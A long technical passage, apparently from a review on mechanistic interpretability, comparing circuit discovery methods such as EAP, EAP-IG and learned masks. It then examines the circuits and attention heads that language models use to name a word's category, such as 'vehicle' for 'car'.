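EAP's estimates are rough. Syed and colleagues compared them with exact patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The match was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. EAP was still better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand on two of three tasks, probably because a search only has to rank the important edges near the top. Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first to discard most of the graph, then running ACDC on what remains.

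### When the gradient is flat

EAP measures the slope only at the clean activation, so it can miss an edge that matters. Suppose the metric is $\min(a, 1)$, which rises with an activation $a$ until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. Let $a$ be 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting the activation lowers the metric from 1 to 0, a true effect of 1. But the slope at $a = 2$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 2 × 0 = 0, and it looks irrelevant. Components in real models often saturate in this way.

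Hanna and colleagues addressed the problem by combining EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input:

$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted prompts and $m$ is the number of steps. In the example, five steps put the activation at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, if it moves evenly between the two runs. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. That is still short of the true effect, but the edge is no longer invisible.

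Blending the prompts at the embeddings means that one set of $m$ passes serves all edges at once. A variant blends the activations themselves, layer by layer, so its cost also grows with the depth of the model. Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that three would have done. Even the plain average of the clean and corrupted gradients worked about as well on five of their six tasks. (In the example it gives exactly 1, but only by luck. With a clean activation of 3 it would give 1.5.)

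EAP-IG also works with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a metric that EAP cannot use. Conmy and colleagues recommended this metric, which measures how far the whole output distribution moves from the intact model's, because it needs no list of right and wrong answers. On an unpatched clean run the divergence is zero, its minimum, so every gradient and every EAP score is also zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem because the gradients at the blended points are not zero.

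Hanna and colleagues compared the resulting circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's. The gap was widest for hypernyms and for subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the size of an edge's effect better than EAP, and its ranking of all the edges matched exact patching less closely. But it was better at ranking the top 50 or so edges, which matter most to a small circuit. On indirect object identification (IOI), when scored by logit difference, both methods' circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's behaviour, while circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 80%.

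Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of such errors. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the next term of the Taylor expansion gives

$$\text{effect}\;\approx\;\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $M$ is the metric and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. They found that most of the missing curvature arises in the rest of the network as it responds to the patch. Earlier fixes had used the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. The two quantities differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated, and a correction based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse than no correction.

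They propose scoring every component with the quick estimate, flagging those for which the second term is large relative to the first, and correcting only the flagged ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error by up to 82% when they split the change into five steps. Splitting matters where the metric is flat. In the $\min(a,1)$ example, the curvature at the clean activation is also zero, so a single correction would still give 0, while five steps again give 0.8.

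### From scored edges to a circuit

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is to keep the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores. The resulting circuit often includes heads with no incoming edges in the circuit, which receive only corrupted input, and heads with no outgoing edges, which can't affect the output. Researchers prune both, along with any edges that pruning leaves disconnected. For subject–verb agreement, EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP, on which much of the model depends, and pruning removed every edge from its circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

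Hanna and colleagues instead built the circuit backwards from the logits. At each step, their greedy algorithm considers only edges that lead into a component already in the circuit, and adds the one with the largest absolute score. Every component then has a path to the output, although some may lack an input and need pruning. The team tried circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 for hard tasks. The usual target is to recover at least 85% of the model's behaviour, and they hoped to do so with 1% to 2% of the edges, or roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small.

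Selecting edges by absolute score keeps those with large negative scores, which work against the right answer, as the negative name mover heads do in IOI. Leaving them out gives a circuit that performs the task better but describes what the model does less accurately.

### What faithfulness measures

The 85% refers to faithfulness. To measure it, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted run. If $m(C)$ is the average score under this treatment, $m(N)$ the full model's score on clean prompts and $m(\varnothing)$ its score on corrupted prompts, then

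$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

The formula has the same form as the recovery score for a single patch. In the invented bridge example, the model scored +1.2 on "inspected" and -0.8 on "flooded". A circuit that scores +0.9 has a faithfulness of 1.7/2.0 = 85%.

Faithfulness can be below 0% or above 100%. A circuit that scores +1.6 on the bridge prompts has a faithfulness of 2.4/2.0 = 120%. Values above 100% are possible because logit differences have no upper limit, and they occur when the circuit includes the components that favour nouns for people but omits some that suppress those nouns. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a negative value means the circuit does worse than the fully corrupted model.

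A similar test starts from the corrupted prompt and patches in the circuit's saved clean activations, as Punzo and colleagues did for animacy. But those activations already contain the results of computation by the whole clean model. For example, a "circuit" might consist of only one MLP in the last layer and its edge to the logits. The MLP's saved output may reflect the verb "inspected", so patching it into the "flooded" run could recover a good part of the preference for people. The faithfulness test instead corrupts everything outside the circuit, including all of this MLP's inputs. The MLP then computes its corrupted output, and the circuit scores exactly 0%. The faithfulness test therefore measures whether the circuit can do the whole computation from the input onwards, while patching measures only whether the circuit's saved activations are enough to recover the result.

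Some researchers remove the rest of the model more drastically, by setting it to zero or to an average. This can give the same circuit a very different score, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that faithfulness can even be higher for the worse of two circuits of the same size found by the same method.

### Learning which components to keep

EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching all score each edge as if it were the only one to change. A circuit corrupts thousands of edges at once, and their joint effect need not be the sum of the separate ones. Learned masks avoid this assumption. Each edge or component gets an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and the model runs with a blend of that component's own activation and its corrupted one:

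$$\alpha\,h+(1-\alpha)\,h'$$

where $h$ is the component's own activation, $h'$ its value in the corrupted run and $\alpha$ the weight. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights together, rewarding masks that preserve the model's behaviour and penalising masks that keep too much. At the end, the researcher rounds the weights to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an early version, subnetwork probing, as a rival to ACDC.

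Such training is sensitive to its settings, and each run gives a circuit of only one size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, dealt with both problems by training one mask for all sizes. Each component $i$ has a score $s_i$. At every training step they pick a circuit size $k$ at random and set the weights to

$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ is a constant chosen so that the weights add up to $k$. Components with higher scores always get higher weights, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like a set of Russian dolls. No separate penalty for size is necessary. Training separate masks for each size cost about 50 times as much. The method also has a close relation to EAP-IG: Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of simple gradient descent, its scores are on average equivalent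 to a form of integrated gradients. The further training is what takes interactions between components into account.

### Keeping token positions apart

The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues specified where in the sentence each head acts. Standard EAP and EAP-IG lose this information because they add up an edge's scores over all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two resulting errors. If an edge scores 100 at one position and -100 at another, the scores cancel and the edge is left out of the circuit. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

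When the edges of GPT-2 small were ranked for IOI with and without cancellation, the two lists of the top 1% differed by 17%, compared with 4% for the same ranking method on different samples of prompts. Overestimating widespread edges made about as large a difference.

Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions, which the ordinary graph lacks. For a head at "of" in "Roses are a type of", PEAP corrupts only the key or the value at "Roses", calculates how the head's output would change, and multiplies that change by the gradient. The resulting circuit can therefore show that a head matters because of the information it receives from "Roses".

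Scores from different prompts can be combined only if the positions correspond, which they don't in ordinary text. Haklay and colleagues label stretches of each prompt by their role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. Labels from a language model worked about as well as labels designed by people. On the greater-than task, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary circuits but used orders of magnitude fewer edges. The comparison favours them somewhat, because an edge in an ordinary circuit is included at every position. For category judgements, this approach could distinguish retrieving a category at the noun from using it at the end of the sentence.

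### Accounting for backups

Backup heads distort rankings as well as ablation results. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) corrupted the main name mover heads in the IOI circuit as a group and measured an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup heads, so a ranking based on these numbers puts the backup heads ahead of the main ones.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues take their remedy from the philosophy of causation. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would have broken had hers missed, the breaking depends on her throw once we hold fixed that his rock never hit the bottle. In a model, this means corrupting the component under test while holding some later components, called witnesses, at their clean values so that they cannot compensate. Averaged over many choices of witnesses, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.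 Unlike the search by Gong and colleagues, this approach does not require the researcher to know the main heads in advance.

Testing every combination of components and witnesses is impossible, so the JuntaLearner method learns which sets are worth testing. It keeps one adjustable number for each head. At every step it draws several sets of heads, favouring those with high numbers but with some randomness, and corrupts all the heads in each set together. It then raises the numbers of the heads in the sets whose corruption most harmed performance on the task. The sets start large, to reveal effects that appear only when several heads fail together, and shrink during training, which helps separate the important heads from the rest.

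The evaluation covered five tasks in each of three models and used two measures besides faithfulness. "Kill" is the share of the task's performance lost when the circuit is corrupted, and "net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. Each measure was averaged over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits.

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
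| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The figures for exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG are for rankings by signed scores, which did better here than rankings by absolute scores. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely improves on exact patching of single heads, which does not account for interactions. Its clearer advantage is speed in large models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 for exact patching, but it was slower than exact patching in the two smaller models. The witnesses contributed less than the example suggests. Holding all of them fixed lowered every score in GPT-2 small and Llama, and improved only the net score in the Qwen model. Most of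 the benefit seems to have come from testing heads in sets. The main experiments covered only attention heads, which is a serious limitation for category judgements because MLPs may do much of the computation involved.

### How the methods compare on MIB

Before 2025, researchers mostly tested new methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, standardised the prompts, corrupted prompts, models and scoring. Its four tasks, none of which is a semantic category judgement, are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

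Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, so higher is better and circuits that outperform the full model raise the score. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better and deviations in either direction count as errors. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help the model do a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does. CMD is usually the better metric for studying how a model distinguishes categories.

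The table gives the CMD for the three combinations of task and model on which every type of method could run.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
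| EAP-style scores for whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across all tasks and both measures. Scoring whole components did poorly because including a head or MLP counts as including all its outgoing edges, so these circuits reach the edge limit quickly.

Exact patching's weak results in Qwen are surprising, because EAP and EAP-IG are only approximations of it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts, because each one took so much compute, and that the effect of changing a single edge may not predict the effect of changing thousands together. Such interactions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the mask adjusts many edges at once and was not the best method either. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to solve IOI with a circuit they had specified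 beforehand. Given one edge from that circuit and one from outside it, EAP-IG with blended activations would rank the true edge higher about 81% of the time, and exact patching only 28%.

These numbers are of limited use for judging small circuits because the area gives equal weight to every percentage point of circuit size. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges, the range that most circuit researchers care about, account for only about 5% of the score. Random circuits score about 0.75 instead of 1 only because the largest circuit is the complete model.

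*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR from 1.85 with EAP-IG to 2.43. Another team kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how edges were selected, mainly by discarding those whose scores changed sign between samples of the prompts. It matched or beat EAP-IG's CMD on most tasks, but did much worse on the colour questions in Llama-3.1-8B (a CMD of 0.45, compared with EAP-IG's 0.14). A third team scored whole paths from input to output, which worked well for IOI in GPT-2 small but badly in Qwen.

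Another option is to improve the gradient. RelP, a variant of attribution patching, does this by changing the backward-pass rules for parts of the network such as attention. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

In September 2026, Matryoshka attribution ranked first on the public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does. They produce the behaviour very well but are not close copies of the model. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the released circuits with JuntaLearner's on twelve combinations of task and model, they subtracted each CMD from 1 and summed the results. JuntaLearner scored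 9.1 out of 12, and Matryoshka attribution scored 1.0. But when they gave small circuits more weight and no credit or penalty for exceeding the full model, Matryoshka attribution was ahead on faithfulness and JuntaLearner on kill and net. No single method is best for every purpose, and researchers who report only one of these measures may unintentionally favour their own method.

### What CircuitKIT makes routine

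Until recently, each of these methods had its own code, and trying a new task meant writing the prompt pairs and the code connecting the programs by hand. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) introduces CircuitKIT, a library that provides thirteen discovery methods through one interface. The team has tested six of them, including EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC, across several families of models. Hypernymy is one of the library's sixteen built-in tasks, so finding a first circuit for it now takes a few lines of code.

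The library also automates much of the prompt preparation. A user can supply a spreadsheet and a sentence template, and CircuitKIT fills in the clean and corrupted prompts and drops pairs whose tokens don't line up. Before the search, it checks, for example, whether each answer is a single token and whether the model gets enough of the prompts right. Two of the methods need no corrupted prompts, but without a contrast, nothing restricts the search to the category. A circuit for "The bridge was inspected by the" may then include the components that make the model predict a noun of any kind.

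CircuitKIT can measure a finished circuit's faithfulness with the components outside it either set to corrupted values or removed. It can also compare the circuit with random ones of the same size, repeat the search on other samples of prompts, reword the prompts, and try the circuit on a related task. These tests disagree, so it is worth running several. For IOI in Gemma-2-2B, an EAP-IG circuit had a faithfulness of 100% with corrupted values outside it, but only 24% when Seth and colleagues set everything outside it to zero. Repeated searches were more consistent, with circuits from different random samples having an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.80 to 0.92 across six models and two tasks.

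Seth and colleagues also ran the six well-tested methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, comparing each method's top 15 components with 15 heads from the hand-made circuit. EAP and EAP-IG each found 60% of the heads and took under a minute and a half, including evaluation. ACDC found 13% in 55 minutes, but it was at a disadvantage because it had to fit its edges into a fixed number of components. Contextual decomposition, which tracks the relevant part of each activation forward through the model, found none of the heads, yet its circuit had a faithfulness of 89% by one test and 100% by the other. Twelve of its top 15 components were MLPs. The hand-made circuit contains no MLPs because Wang and colleagues did not analyse them, so the lack of overlap does not show that the method found the wrong components.

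## Which components name the category a word belongs to?

A hypernym is a word for the category another word belongs to, as "flower" is for "rose". Hanna and colleagues reported the first circuits for naming hypernyms in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, where they compared the edge-scoring methods EAP and EAP-IG on this task and five others.

Hanna and colleagues used prompts such as "diamonds, and other", which a model should continue with "gems" or "gemstones". For the corrupted prompt, they replaced "diamonds" with a word from another category, such as "cars". In ordinary text, "and other" often connects a word to its hypernym, the name of a category it belongs to, and in 1992 Marti Hearst used such phrases to collect hypernyms automatically. Hanna and colleagues chose this wording so that even a weak model would name the category.

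The score was the difference in probability between correct and incorrect category words. GPT-2 small did poorly on many of the prompts, so they dropped every prompt with a score below 0.1, which left 198. On these, the model averaged 0.21 with the clean prompts and -0.07 with the corrupted ones. A circuit with 85% faithfulness therefore has to score about 0.17:

$$-0.07+0.85\times\big(0.21-(-0.07)\big)\approx 0.17$$

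Because of the filter, the circuit describes only how GPT-2 small handles words whose category it names fairly reliably, not hypernyms in general.

### A faithful circuit that may still be incomplete

Even with 2,000 edges, EAP's circuit was only about halfway to full faithfulness, which corresponds to a score of roughly 0.07. EAP-IG reached full faithfulness at that size with KL divergence as its loss. But 2,000 edges are about 6% of GPT-2 small's graph, three times the upper end of Hanna and colleagues' target of 1% to 2%. Hypernymy circuits were also especially hard to find in the two larger models they tried, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B.

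The perfect score is a little suspicious because EAP-IG only estimates the effects that exact patching measures, yet neither circuit built from exact patching scores did as well. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have left out important heads that work against the right answer.

For example, suppose some components raise the score by 0.40 and others lower it by 0.12, so that the full model scores 0.28 more on clean prompts than on corrupted ones. A circuit with 70% of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful one also gains 0.28, so its faithfulness is 100% despite the missing components. Choosing edges by the absolute size of their estimated scores is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the scores for the harmful components are large enough to be selected.

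### Why shared components don't mean shared abilities

Naming a category resembles recalling a fact, since both require the model to retrieve something about a word from its weights. Hanna and colleagues tested this resemblance using another of their tasks, in which the model should complete prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". For each task, they took the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness, and they compared the two circuits in two ways.

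The hypernymy and capitals circuits had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.58, where IoU is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. That is high for two different tasks, although every pair of tasks had an IoU of at least about 0.25. Cross-task faithfulness, measured by running each circuit on the other task's prompts, was 0.61 for the hypernymy circuit on capitals but only 0.20 for the capitals circuit on hypernyms.

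A single overlap figure can't predict both results, because IoU is the same in either direction and faithfulness is not. Circuit size accounts for part of the difference. If a circuit of 100 components contains all 60 components of a smaller one, their IoU is 0.6. The larger circuit may well do both tasks, but the smaller one lacks 40 components that the larger one's task may need. The hypernymy circuit was much larger than the others, and it was moderately faithful even on subject–verb agreement and gender-stereotyped pronouns, which have little to do with retrieving facts. Some of its success on capitals may therefore come from including so much of the model.

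Size can't be the whole explanation. Hanna and colleagues also measured how much of one circuit is contained in another, which does depend on the direction of the comparison. This measure reflected the hypernymy circuit's wide coverage, but it overestimated how similar hypernymy was to other tasks, including greater-than, in which the model completes a range of years.

Two circuits can use the same heads and MLPs but pass information between them through different edges. The hypernymy and capitals circuits had many components in common, but their overlap in edges was not especially high. By contrast, the circuits for finding a capital's country and a country's capital had an edge IoU of about 0.4, and each worked well on the other's task.

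IoU also counts every edge equally, although some edges matter far more than others. For example, a circuit without the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP may fail completely. The same problem affects comparisons within a single task. For indirect object identification (IOI), the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made circuit had 0% faithfulness.

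Overlap is still informative when it is very high or very low. Across all pairs of tasks, its correlation with cross-task faithfulness was 0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges. Overlap is least useful at moderate values such as 0.58, where a researcher would most want to know whether two tasks use the same mechanism.

### Hypernyms in larger models

GPT-2 small does poorly at the task, so its circuit may not resemble those in other models. In a later comparison of ten tasks, Hanna and colleagues tested prompts such as "Roses are a type of" on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2, Mistral and OLMo. All five named the right category at least 97% of the time.

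For each model and task, Hanna and colleagues ranked the edges with EAP-IG and kept as few as they could while recovering 85% of the model's score. They repeated the search with a target of 90%, and separately looked for circuits made of whole components. The table gives the average share of the model in each circuit. It has eleven rows because they also included the reverse of the country-to-capital task.

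| Task | Edges, 85% target | Edges, 90% target | Whole components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms | 4.75% | 4.44% | 23% |
| Tracking which object is in which box | 4.54% | 4.72% | 32% |
| Indirect object identification | 3.24% | 4.06% | 36% |
| Colours of objects | 3.00% | 3.28% | 23% |
| Choosing between "ever" and "never" | 2.24% | 2.44% | 37% |
| Plurals of made-up nouns | 2.08% | 1.11% | 25% |
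| Capital to country | 1.78% | 1.42% | 25% |
| Greater-than | 1.05% | 1.83% | 21% |
| Country to capital | 0.99% | 0.98% | 20% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.71% | 0.77% | 33% |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.40% | 0.40% | 14% |

At the 85% target, naming a category needed more edges than any other task, and almost five times as many as naming a capital. These counts are approximate. A higher target should need at least as many edges, but the hypernymy circuit shrank slightly when the target rose to 90%, so the search results must vary somewhat. The ranking also depends on the unit of measurement, since the hypernymy circuit had fewer whole components than the circuit for subject–verb agreement.

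Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, offer a possible reason for the large number of edges. They trained probes to recognise four relations between words in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They also used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features, and patched the features that seemed to encode each relation. Hypernymy (from "rose" to "flower") was encoded redundantly and was hard to suppress. Hyponymy, the reverse relation, relied on a compact set of features and was easier to disrupt by ablation.

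If many components each supply a little of the information about a category, a circuit needs many edges to recover 85% of the behaviour. Components that only back each other up would not increase the number of edges needed, because a faithful circuit needs only one of several interchangeable routes. The evidence is also indirect, since Diera and Scherp measured how patching changed the signals their probes detected, not whether it changed a model's prediction of "flower". Patching shifted those signals reliably in Llama but only weakly or inconsistently in the two smaller models.

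### What the MLPs contribute

Diera and Scherp found that the signals for these relations peaked in the middle layers and were stronger in the MLP pathways than in attention. This fits the expectation that MLPs help link "roses" to "flower". The circuits Hanna and colleagues found provide little evidence about the role of MLPs in hypernymy in particular, because every circuit for every task included every MLP.

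About 69% of the edges common to all the circuits ran from one MLP to another, and they spanned the whole depth of the models. Hanna and colleagues call this common part an "MLP backbone". Without it, the circuits were at most half as large. The backbone's function is uncertain. Other researchers have proposed that MLPs assemble words from tokens, store facts or do work specific to one task, and a model could need all three to complete "Roses are a type of".

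An MLP's presence in a hypernymy circuit is therefore not evidence that it stores the link between a word and its category. Stronger evidence would be that replacing the MLP changes the model's prediction from "flower" to "gem" without changing unrelated predictions.

### Linguistic knowledge or knowledge of the world?

Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language together with reasoning or knowledge of the world). In the human brain, a network of regions responds to language but not to tasks such as mathematics. Hanna and colleagues designed the comparison to test whether language models develop a similar division without anyone building it in.

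Hypernymy is a disputed case because knowing that a rose is a flower could plausibly be knowledge about the word or about roses. Hanna and colleagues classed it as formal because Mahowald and colleagues count word meaning as part of linguistic form. Brain studies have found that the language network responds when people judge whether replacing a word with a synonym preserves a sentence's meaning, and synonymy is closely related to hypernymy. But some researchers see little difference between word meaning and world knowledge, and others regard hypernymy as closer to reasoning.

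The overlap between circuits' edges seemed to link hypernymy to world knowledge, or at least to something other than grammar. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by their patterns of edge IoU, hypernymy joined IOI, object tracking and the colour questions, all of which they had classed as functional. But the formal tasks did not form a group of their own, and greater-than, an uncontroversially functional task, was grouped with them.

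Circuit size may explain both of these surprises. The IoU of two circuits can't exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger. Going by the average sizes in the table, the IoU could be at most about 0.08 between hypernyms and gendered pronouns, but up to about 0.96 between hypernyms and object tracking. The group that hypernymy joined consists of the four largest circuits, and greater-than has a small circuit, like several of the formal tasks. A test in Llama 3 also supports this explanation. The model's circuit for repeating the last of four random tokens, a task that doesn't involve meaning, overlapped slightly more with those four circuits than with the rest.

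The overlaps were also low in general. The median edge IoU between two tasks was 0.11, compared with less than 0.02 for most pairings of a real circuit with an artificial one of the same size. Even three near-identical greater-than tasks, about dates, prices and number sequences, had edge IoUs of only 0.25 to 0.31 in Llama 3, so a low IoU can still indicate a close relationship.

Hanna and colleagues got a different result with cross-task faithfulness, which groups tasks by which circuits can perform them. Hypernymy was grouped with subject–verb agreement and the other formal tasks. It stayed in that group when they raised the target to 90%, and when they built circuits from whole components or from single neurons (here, individual numbers in a component's output). Cross-task faithfulness is better evidence than overlap because it gives weight to the parts of a circuit that affect the answer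 most.

The evidence for a linguistic classification is weak, because most circuits performed other tasks badly. Median cross-task faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones. Between the two groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Cross-task faithfulness can also be misleadingly high when a circuit omits components that oppose the right answer. Hanna and colleagues suggest that models have a loose pool of mechanisms for formal tasks, and that different combinations of these mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. On that view, hypernymy uses mechanisms from the pool, but no single module handles both hypernymy and grammar.

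### Heads that get "vehicle" from "car"

Attention heads are easier to interpret than a list of thousands of edges, because a researcher can see where each head attends and what it adds to the output.

Attention patterns differ between true and false category statements. *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs* (Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue, 2024) tested BERT, an older model that reads a whole sentence at once, on sentences such as "I like ravens and other animals". The control sentences replaced "animals" with "people", a category of similar generality, or with "crows", a similar kind of bird. A simple classifier given only the attention between the two nouns identified the type of sentence 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The controls make it unlikely that similarity between the nouns explains the result. But BERT did not have to name the category, and Regneri and colleagues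 did not alter any attention heads, so the attention might reflect the oddness of the false sentences without affecting any category judgement.

Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, looked for the attention heads that retrieve the category. They studied Vicuna-33B, a version of Llama trained on conversations, which has 60 layers of 52 heads. In a simplified version of their prompts, "Tom has a car. Lisa has a piano. So Tom has a kind of", the model must identify what Tom has and then name its category, "vehicle".

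Ni and colleagues worked backwards from the answer with a gradient method based on EAP-IG, choosing by hand at each step whether to trace a head's query, key or value. In the order in which the model computes them, the main steps are as follows. (Head 28.8 is head 8 in layer 28.)

1. At the second "Tom", induction heads (12.8 and 15.47) attend to "car" and bring information about it to that position.
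2. At the final "of", the heads 14.7, 15.0 and 21.11 attend to the second "Tom" and collect this information. Ni and colleagues call them higher-order local heads.
3. Pre-predicting heads (18.13, 19.28 and 23.9) then attend from "of" directly to "car". Their output helps to form the queries of later heads.
4. Predicting heads (24.6, 28.8 and 35.8) also attend to "car", and they raise the logit of "vehicle".

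The predicting heads resemble the name mover heads in IOI, but they produce a related word instead of copying one. Each prompt began with a solved example, which also influenced attention. Heads 15.4 and 16.10 carried a signal from the example's answer to the end of the prompt, where it helped activate both the local heads and the predicting heads. An example of "kind of" can therefore prepare the model to retrieve a category instead of repeating "car".

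Only the last step was specific to categories. The predicting head was 26.23 when the prompt asked for a city's country and 25.2 when it asked what an object is used for. But the heads that help to find the right word (12.8, 15.47, 15.0 and 18.13) appeared in all three circuits. A similar arrangement in GPT-2 small could explain why its circuits for hypernyms and capitals shared many components without being interchangeable, although nobody has traced the individual heads there.

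### How strong is the evidence for these heads?

The evidence is better for the heads that find "car" than for those that produce "vehicle". Ni and colleagues forced several groups of heads to attend to the intended word. Across their tasks, this raised Vicuna's accuracy, and the pre-predicting heads had the largest effect. They did not intervene on the predicting heads, because those differ between relations. The claim that head 28.8 and the other predicting heads retrieve the category therefore rests on gradient estimates and on the heads' attention.

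The model's mistakes also suggest that finding the right object is the harder part. Ni and colleagues checked 100 wrong answers by hand. In 88 of them, Vicuna had applied the relation to the wrong object, for example by naming the category of something that belonged to another person. Only six were unrelated to any object in the prompt.

The source of "vehicle" is less clear. In the benchmark's prompts, a shuffled list of possible answers came before the sentences about people, so "vehicle" was probably already in the text. The heads may have made one of the listed words more likely without retrieving it entirely from the model's weights. Earlier MLPs may also have added the category to the residual stream at "car", in which case the heads only moved it to the end. Replacing the MLP outputs at "car" while holding the heads' attention fixed would help distinguish these possibilities. "Roses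 are a type of" would be a cleaner prompt for this test because it contains neither the answer nor a second noun that could be confused with the first.

### Negated prompts

Ni and colleagues also traced prompts with "not", such as "Tom has a car. Lisa has a piano. So Tom does not have a", where the model has to answer with the other person's object, "piano". At the second "Tom", heads 9.51 and 14.40 attend to "Lisa", and heads 17.19 and 18.9 carry the information about her to the end of the prompt. Head 24.27 attends to "not" and contributes less. Together, these heads lead a new set of predicting heads (30.19, 36.47 and 46.36) to attend to "piano".

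The heads that responded to the solved example also differed between the two kinds of prompt. Ni and colleagues found two "True heads" (14.18 and 14.46) for the "kind of" prompts and two "False heads" (14.0 and 15.51) for the negated prompts. In prompts that required a Yes or No answer, True heads were active when a statement matched the facts in the prompt, and False heads were active when it did not. Head 15.4, which carries information from the solved example to the end of the prompt, belonged to both circuits.

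These results do not show how negation affects the retrieval of a category, because the negated prompts added "not" and also required the model to repeat an object instead of naming its kind. Ni and colleagues attribute the new predicting heads to the switch to repeating an object. For a prompt such as "So Tom does not have a kind of", the model would have to choose the piano and then name its category, and heads 24.6, 28.8 and 35.8 might still name it. Ni and colleagues did not trace the circuit for this kind of prompt. They limited the circuit analysis to eight tasks that Vicuna performed accurately, and negation made the benchmark's tasks considerably harder.

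## Which components separate animate from inanimate?

Language models rarely have to name animacy the way they name "vehicle" as the category of "car". English has few markers that distinguish living or intentional beings from inanimate things, and expresses the distinction mostly by restricting which words go together. For example, "think" and "walk" can take "person" as a subject but not normally "rock". A model trained only on text has to learn the distinction from such restrictions.

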